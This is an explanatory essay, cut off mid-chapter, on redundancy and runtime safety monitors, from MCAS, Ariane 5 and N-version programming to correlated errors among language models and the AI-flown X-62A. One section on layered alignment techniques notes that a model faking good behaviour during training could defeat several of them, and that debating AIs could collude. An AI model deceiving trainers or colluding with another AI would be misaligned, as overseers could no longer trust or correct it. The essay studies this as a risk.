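In October 2019 Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It would activate only if both vanes agreed, and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. On flight 610, comparing the vanes would have prevented the first activation. If both vanes had been wrong in the same way, the limit of one activation would have stopped the effects of repeated activations from adding up, and the limit on MCAS's strength would have let the pilots hold the nose up.

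When two sensors disagree, a computer can detect a problem but can't determine which sensor is wrong. At one point on flight 610, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one read −3. Those two numbers alone are not enough to determine whether the aircraft is about to stall, so the repaired system does nothing in such cases. With a third reading of −2 degrees, the computer could discard the 18 and keep working. Engineers often do this by using the middle of the three values.

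Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a falsely high reading during a flight, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false activation | Chance that MCAS is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | none from this fault |
| Two sensors, which must agree | at most 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Three sensors, with voting | at most about 1 in 3 billion | at most about 1 in 3 billion |

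Two sensors are enough to prevent false activations, and they do this slightly better than three because there are more pairs among three sensors that could fail together. A third sensor lets the function keep working when one fails. The MAX can do without MCAS for the rest of a flight, as it did on the way to Jakarta after the captain used the cutout switches. A driverless car on a busy road cannot stop steering when two sensors disagree, so it needs either a way to decide between them or a safe fallback.

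These figures also assume that failures are independent. Each vane on the MAX contained two devices for measuring its angle, and the repair shop's test equipment could have given both the same error. If ice froze two vanes in the same position, they would outvote a third that was working.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency allowed the MAX to fly again in January 2021 with a system that compared two vanes, but it wanted Boeing to add a third angle of attack reading later, calculated from other instruments. A calculated reading is less likely than a third vane to be wrong for the same reason as the other two, such as ice or a bad repair. The agency also allowed pilots to disconnect the device that shakes the control column when it gave a false warning, which would remove one of the distractions that both crews had faced.

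### Whether simplicity caused the crashes

A second sensor would probably have saved both aircraft, since the other vane on each gave a very different reading. But the simplicity of MCAS does not fully explain the crash of flight 610. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, in chronological order and without ranking them, and only one is the reliance on a single sensor. Four others concern Boeing's assumptions, its incomplete review of the alarms, the missing information on MCAS and the missing warning. Two concern the vane's calibration and the test after installation. The last two are the previous crew's incomplete report and the difficulties of the crew on flight 610.

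The older 737s are also evidence against blaming simplicity alone. KNKT counted 27 cases between 2001 and 2018, including the flight to Jakarta, in which a 737's control column shook during or shortly after take-off. Crews turned back in 18 of them, diverted in three and flew on to their destination in five, and KNKT does not know what the remaining crew decided. Without MCAS, a bad vane gave pilots a false alarm and wrong displays, but it did not move the tail. Boeing turned this tolerable fault into a deadly one by adding MCAS, so by this reasoning the MAX crashed because it was more complex than its predecessor.

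The repair added no sensors either. It used a vane already on the aircraft, and two of the three changes only restricted what MCAS could do. A function needs more redundancy when it can do more harm, but Boeing had more than quadrupled the power of MCAS without adding a check on its input. In Doyle's example, too, stronger corrections reduced the error the controller could tolerate.

Investigators still disagree about the pilots' part in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, names MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The report omitted the comments of the American investigators, who thought it paid too little attention to human performance. They published the comments themselves (NTSB 2022) and later added further objections (NTSB 2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* states that mistakes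 in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but reports that some people involved in the investigation considered the pilots' performance even more important.

Better flying might well have saved flight 302, but that does not make the original design acceptable. If a vane fails once in 10 million hours and the design must not cause more than one crash in a billion hours, 99 out of 100 crews have to recover from the failure. At KNKT's higher estimate of the failure rate for the MAX, 999 out of 1,000 would have to. Of the three crews known to have faced such a failure, one recovered, with help from a third pilot.

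## Backup computers that failed together on Ariane 5

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, had two units for measuring its motion, including a spare that was running and ready to take over. The rocket still broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to start its main engine, because the same software error disabled both units.

### How both units stopped

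Ariane 5's main computer needed to know which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. It got this from an inertial reference unit, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer. The two units had identical hardware and software, and the main computer would switch to the spare if the active one failed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence, timed from the engine command:

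1. At 36.7 seconds, the spare unit's software tried to convert a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large, so the software raised an error.
2. The unit's specification required it to shut down its processor after any such error, and it did.
3. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit hit the same error and shut down too. In place of flight data it sent a diagnostic message.
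4. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, broke up, and then destroyed itself as designed.

The number came from a routine that aligns the unit before launch, while the rocket stands still. After lift-off its results are meaningless. On the older Ariane 4, designers let the routine run on into the flight so that the launch crew could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without a new 45-minute alignment. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

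### Old code on a new flight path

On Ariane 4, the number could not get close to the limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. This was a distribution shift, even though the code was hand-written rather than learned. The code worked for the flights its programmers had in mind but failed on the first flight outside that range.

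The programmers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed physical limits or a large margin kept those values safe. That belief was correct on Ariane 4 for the variable that later overflowed, but the board found no sign that anyone had checked it against flight data.

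The companies and agencies involved also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. Other engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but they used a software model in place of the real units because they considered the units proven, partly by their use on Ariane 4. The board concluded that feeding simulated flight signals to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the error.

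The overflow was in a useless routine and need not have mattered if the units had not been designed to shut down in response. That rule makes sense for random faults. If a chip fails in one unit, that unit's readings may be wrong, so the safest response is to shut it down and use the other, which is very unlikely to fail in the same second. But a design error is in both units from the start, and both meet the same flight conditions at the same time. The board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. It considered both units to be in working order when they shut down, and thought they could have kept sending their best estimates.

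### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy is to have separate teams write different software for each unit. Engineers call this N-version programming, and several industries were using it by the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed.

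But two programs that make the same mistake don't disagree. Supporters of the method expected such shared mistakes to be rare, and Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. It failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

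Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

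The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. All the shared faults in the first analysis involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. A more likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

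### The critics' reply and the value of voting

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had tested only a casual classroom process. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. NASA's follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used a method closely related to UCLA's, and one of the critics had worked on it. It also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson accepted that all these experiments used students, and nobody knew how often professionals would make the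 same mistakes as each other.

They had never argued that separate versions were useless, and their own results show a large benefit. If three programs vote, the group fails only when at least two of them fail. The table gives average failures per million inputs.

| Experiment | Programs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
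| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 |

In the 1986 experiment, voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of about 17, to about 40 per million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs. Voting was still worth using, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate about fortyfold.

The last row comes from a recent repeat of the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents, which write and test software by themselves. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs used the circle that passes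 through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting worked well against mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

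### What a small shared cause does

Suppose two channels do the same job and each fails once in 1,000 uses, like the imaginary camera and radar that missed pedestrians. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about 5 times in 100,000 uses. That is about 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together, per million uses | Three channels fail together, per million uses |
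|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third channel hardly helps against a shared cause, which disables it too. Better workmanship inside each channel also does little. If shared causes account for 5% of a channel's failures, halving the failures that affect only one channel reduces the figure for joint failure from 51 to 50. Engineers have to find and remove the shared cause. For the overflow on Ariane 5 the share was 100%, so ten identical units would have been no safer than one.

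### Mobileye's two ways of seeing

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and driverless systems, has designed its sensing systems to be independent of each other. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate pictures of the car's surroundings, one from cameras and the other from radar and lidar. Many driverless cars instead combine the data from all their sensors into one picture. The company ran one fleet of test cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. Mobileye calculates the chance that both systems miss a critical object by multiplying their separate chances of missing it, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

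*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing systems that each have a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then one in 100 million, ten times better than the goal of one in 10 million.

If 5% of failures have a shared cause, both systems fail together about once in 200,000 hours. That is 20 times better than one system alone but 50 times worse than the goal. To meet the goal, no more than about one failure in 1,100 can have a shared cause.

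Using different sensors removes many shared causes of failure. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and a mistake in image-reading software has no direct effect on the software that reads radar echoes. But thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar, and both systems might misjudge an object that neither development team had thought of. Mobileye also applies the same safety rules to both systems' output, so an error in those rules would affect both.

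An earlier Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), makes the weaker assumption that the systems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, where c is a constant. The target, with three systems and a majority vote, is less than one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. A small c would preserve most of the benefit of redundancy, but in the example with a 5% share, c is about 500. The value of c also tends to rise as the systems improve. If engineers halved both shared and separate failures, c would double to about 1,000. To keep it at 500, they would have to cut shared failures to a quarter of their original rate.

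Mobileye expects to validate each system with tens of thousands of hours of driving data instead of millions. Testing the systems separately can show how often each one fails, but not how often both fail together. To measure joint failures, engineers would have to run both systems on the same roads at the same time, and such failures should be so rare that they would again need a vast amount of driving. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical systems need. Engineers can still search for joint failures in fog, glare and other conditions likely to cause them, and remove the causes they find.

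### AI models that make the same mistakes

Learned systems add a further problem, because engineers can't read them to find out whether two of them share a fault. They can measure it from the outside as an error correlation, which is 0 if two models' mistakes are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same inputs. When each fails with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both fail is:

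- p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures have a correlation of 0.05, both fail together in 51 of every million uses, the same rate as if 5% of each channel's failures came from a shared cause. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies this reasoning to networks that recognise objects for driverless cars, and warns that unless the networks' errors are independent, redundancy does not reduce the amount of test data needed.

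The best measurements come from language models, and most show correlations far above 0.05. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models in forecasting real events. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

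These correlations limit how much voting can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often picked a wrong one.

Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as expected from the pairwise correlations. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

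Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly.

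These models accepted so many false claims that their errors would often have coincided even if they had been independent. In a system whose channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, nearly all joint failures would come from the correlation between channels. Lowering that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint failures by more than a quarter, but there would still be about 260 times as many as if the channels failed independently.

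Engineers get more from diversity if they measure it instead of inferring it from which company made each model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for measured diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest drop was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On that test they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right. That tradeoff could benefit a machine that can safely slow down or stop when its models disagree.

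All these models answer questions in text, so we can infer little from their correlations about how often two driving networks would miss the same pedestrian, but the correlations do show that separate companies can build models with very similar faults. Companies often train on the same public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives both as reasons to treat a difference in vendor as weak evidence of independence.

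### Layers of AI safety techniques

The same question arises for alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. No known technique is fully reliable, so AI companies plan to use several at once. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them.

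They concluded that three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A model that only pretended to behave well during training might therefore get past all three.

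Two other techniques have more complementary weaknesses. In one, two AIs debate in front of a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. The other changes how a model represents ideas such as honesty internally. Collusion doesn't affect this method, but a model that was already deceptive might defeat it.

Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Simple arithmetic supports this. If one technique fails 1% of the time, adding a second that fails equally often but shares half its failures with the first leaves a joint failure rate of about 0.5%. Adding an independent technique that fails 10% of the time instead leaves 0.1%. But Dung and Mai stress that their analysis rests on judgement rather than measurement, and a list of shared weaknesses doesn't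 show how often each one would matter.

### Whether the backup made things worse

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in nuclear power plants, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, raised a stronger objection to redundancy. They argued that backups can cause accidents. Each backup adds parts that can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Backups can also make people complacent, as when two guards each assume the other is watching, or when managers run a machine harder because they think it is protected.

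The Ariane 5 failure gives little support to the first half of the objection. The spare unit did not interfere with the active one, and a rocket with a single unit of the same design would have broken up at the same moment. The unnecessary complexity was in the alignment routine, which both units were running for no reason.

The second half fits Ariane 5 better. The shutdown rule made sense only because there was a spare, since designers would have had little reason to switch off a single unit in flight. Without the rule, the overflow might have done no harm. Relying on the backup therefore probably helped turn a harmless error into one that destroyed the rocket. But the decision to leave the real units out of the flight simulations had more to do with confidence in the equipment and its record on Ariane 4 than with having a spare.

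*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists the repairs. Engineers would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down their processors when they detected a fault, test the electronics on real flight paths, and review how the rocket handled double failures. These repairs left the architecture unchanged, and the list did not include separately written software for the second unit.

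## A simple safety monitor around an AI-flown fighter jet

The spare unit on Ariane 5 failed because it ran the same program as the active one. A backup can instead run a different, much simpler program that does the job less well but that engineers can check thoroughly. A complex policy controls the machine, and the simple program takes over when the policy is about to cause an accident. This requires a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the policy's actions during operation and can override them. The policy can be as complex as its designers like, but the monitor and the backup must be simple enough for engineers to verify every rule.

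### Sha's Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) explains in a thesis that Sha supervised, it combines two programs so that the whole system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers call it the Simplex architecture, and it has three parts:

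- The main controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
- The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the states from which that controller can recover.

Sha illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that nobody can prove always works and a slow one that is proven. The computer runs the fast program, which may move items but not add, change or delete them, and then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

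A moving machine is harder to protect, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is right. Sha proposes checking where the command would lead, and the monitor lets it through if the simple controller could still recover from there. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control rules of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

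The simple controller also needs protection from the main one. If both run on the same computer and the main controller uses all the processing time, the simple controller can't take over in time. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that software faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between states that are allowed and states that are recoverable. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it can't brake in time. A monitor that waits for a forbidden state therefore acts too late. It has to intervene while the system can still recover, which in the car's case means well before the crash.

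### When a braking monitor has to act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car needs this distance to stop:

- speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 10 = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below 50 metres. If it checks the gap ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should act at 52 metres.

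The calculation doesn't involve the policy, so it holds however good or bad the policy is. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again every time they change the policy, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the design's main advantages. They add that a monitor is no substitute for having some confidence in the policy itself.

The calculation assumes values for the speed, the gap, the delay and the grip of the road. The table shows what happens if one of those values is wrong and the monitor acts when the gap appears to be 50 metres.

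| Actual conditions | Distance needed to stop | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50 m | no impact |
| Wet road that halves the braking | 90 m | 51 km/h |
| Delay of 1 second | 60 m | 36 km/h |
| Real gap 10 m shorter than measured | 50 m | 36 km/h |
| Real speed 25 m/s | 75 m | 57 km/h |

Engineers can add a buffer for such errors. But a monitor always set for a wet road brakes 40 metres too early on a dry one, often for obstacles that the policy was about to avoid.

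Designers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the monitor releases the brakes as soon as the car is back in a recoverable state, the policy may accelerate again, and the car will jerk between braking and accelerating. Keeping the fallback in control until the danger has passed avoids this.

### Learned policies in the X-62A

For more than two decades, the US Air Force Test Pilot School has tested flight controls on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Learned policies began to fly it in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI flight tests that month, against simulated opponents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences between the flight and simulation results (DARPA, 2023).

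The policies had learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in these engagements, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added one before the real flights.

In the air, the policies controlled the aircraft's roll and pitch and how hard it turned. Such a policy might output commands like those in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a neural network flying a simulated X-62A set the throttle, the roll rate and the load on the aircraft in g (1 g is the force of normal gravity).

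A system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits while the policies fly the aircraft. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. According to The Air Current, engineers had proven the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described recoveries in which things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. Gray also said every AI flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

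The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of a related flight test, describes a plan that also gave the neural network its own monitor, with the safety trips as a second switch and the safety pilot as the final safeguard.

These protections let engineers change the policies quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. They loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

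In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

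The test showed that a learned policy could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without a pilot having to intervene. It provided no public evidence that the policy fights better than a person, because the results are classified. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the number of automatic safety trips, so it is unclear how much the policies relied on them. With only 21 flights, a problem that occurred on one flight in eight would still have about a 6% chance of never appearing.

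### A monitor that takes control gradually

A safety trip takes all control away at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a gentler monitor on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot playing the part of the unreliable policy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes two commands:

- command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

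The backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn. λ, the weight given to the backup's command, is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the states from which the turn would still be safe. Suppose λ is 0.5. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second to the left and the backup commands 20 to the right, the aircraft rolls left at 10 degrees a second.

In 14 tests, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it turned away from a forbidden area even while the pilot tried to steer into it. But it exceeded its load limits by fractions of a g. The system had capped the load it commanded, but the real controls overshot the command because their behavior was more complex than the model's.

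Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, and the excess was too small to do harm. But their mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. Doyle's controller also worked perfectly on its model, although a monitor with a wider buffer can tolerate much more error than it could.

In the tests, the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Raising λ faster would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The system also intervened relatively far above the floor. The aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

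### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. In February 2026, The Aviationist reported that Lockheed Martin had tested a missile-evasion policy on the aircraft. In April, policies used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The same month, engineers tested stricter safety rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by the user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

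A real sensor makes the test more realistic, but a faulty reading can then cause errors in both the policy and any monitor that uses the same reading.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, and the kit does not change the aircraft's core software. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that many hard questions remained about how trustworthy such AI policies would be in combat.

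### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Many ordinary F-16s already have a monitor around their human pilots. A pilot can pass out in a hard turn, or become disoriented and fly a working aircraft into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain, and estimates that the automatic system can prevent 98% of them. The system is called Auto GCAS, and it works like this:

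1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer.
3. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, it carries out the manoeuvre.
4. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery, rather than the path it is currently on. A steep dive at high altitude doesn't trigger it, because the aircraft still has room to pull out.

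In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Among the system's requirements, the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions only third. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single needless activation would probably make pilots switch it off.

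Simple arithmetic supports the ranking. Suppose a more sensitive setting prevented 99% of these crashes instead of 98% while switched on, but led one pilot in 50 to switch the system off. It would then prevent only about 97% overall.

Researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an activation would annoy them. Based on the results, engineers decided that an activation was acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would have pulled up by then. The system also has a mode for deliberate low flying, which uses smaller buffers and so gives less protection.

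Like MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, Auto GCAS could crash the aircraft if it acted on false data. A bad navigation reading might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required it to check the equipment it relies on and not to activate if any of that equipment has failed. Pilots train with the system, can interrupt it, and are notified when it starts or stops. Turning itself off is a reasonable response to a fault because a pilot is still flying the aircraft, whereas nothing was left to steer Ariane 5 when its inertial reference units shut down.

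Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of rescues, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while AFRL's page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

### Which road hazards a simple monitor can handle

The ground is an unusually easy hazard for Auto GCAS to handle. It doesn't move, so engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A car's monitor has to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, often using the same learned vision software as the driving policy. If half of the policy's dangerous errors come from objects that the software missed, a monitor relying on the same software can prevent at most the other half.

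A monitor can avoid part of this problem by using less information. The Uber car in Tempe kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. A monitor that braked for anything in the car's path, whatever its label, might have acted sooner, but it would also brake for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

The fallback must also be safe where the machine uses it. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing could be worse than whatever the monitor was meant to prevent. A fighter jet cannot stop in midair, but it can circle at a safe height.

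Finally, engineers must be able to express the hazard as a limit. Flight limits can keep an armed aircraft from breaking up, but they don't stop its policy from firing at the wrong target. The table applies all three conditions to some road hazards.

| Hazard | Limit that engineers could write | Data the monitor needs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected stationary obstacle | stopping distance | gap, speed and grip | brake |
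| Leaving the road | distance from the edge | accurate position, or a visible edge | steer back or stop |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | gap, given the hardest braking expected | that car's distance and speed | brake, if the car behind has room |
| Person hidden by a parked van | maximum speed near blind spots | location of the blind spots | slow down in advance |
| Obstacle that no sensor detects | stopping distance | not available | none, since nothing triggers it |
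| Queue beyond a railway crossing | no entry without space on the far side | map and length of the queue | wait before the crossing |
| Police officer's hand signals | no short rule covers them all | the meaning of each gesture | stopping may block the road |

Some of these limits depend on assumptions about other people. If the car ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The car behind needs 50 metres to stop, so it must leave a gap of at least 25 metres. If a person could step out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car can go no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), because at that speed it covers 5 metres before the brakes respond and 10 metres while braking.

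*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that existing monitors for cars mostly check collisions, road boundaries, and whether a fallback is still possible. It proposes also monitoring longer-term limits, such as whether a vehicle can still finish its route without entering a restricted area.

Each extra limit makes the monitor more complex, and limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One existing design deals with the more urgent danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses the boundary. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The same problem arises when a car must brake for a child while a lorry follows close behind.

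Engineers can use a learned monitor for hazards that no short rule covers. Waymo's validation layer, for example, is based on AI. Such a monitor can respond to more situations, but engineers can't verify it by reading its rules, and it may make the same mistakes as the policy it checks.

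## Tesla's choice of cameras alone

A monitor can't brake for an obstacle that none of the car's sensors detects. Most makers of driverless cars therefore fit cameras, radar and lidar, so that one can detect what another misses, but Tesla relies on cameras alone. It sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Its driverless taxis use a modified version. The design is simple by two of the measures that engineers use, because it has one type of sensor and, since 2024, one large neural network in place of hand-written driving code.

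### The case for cameras

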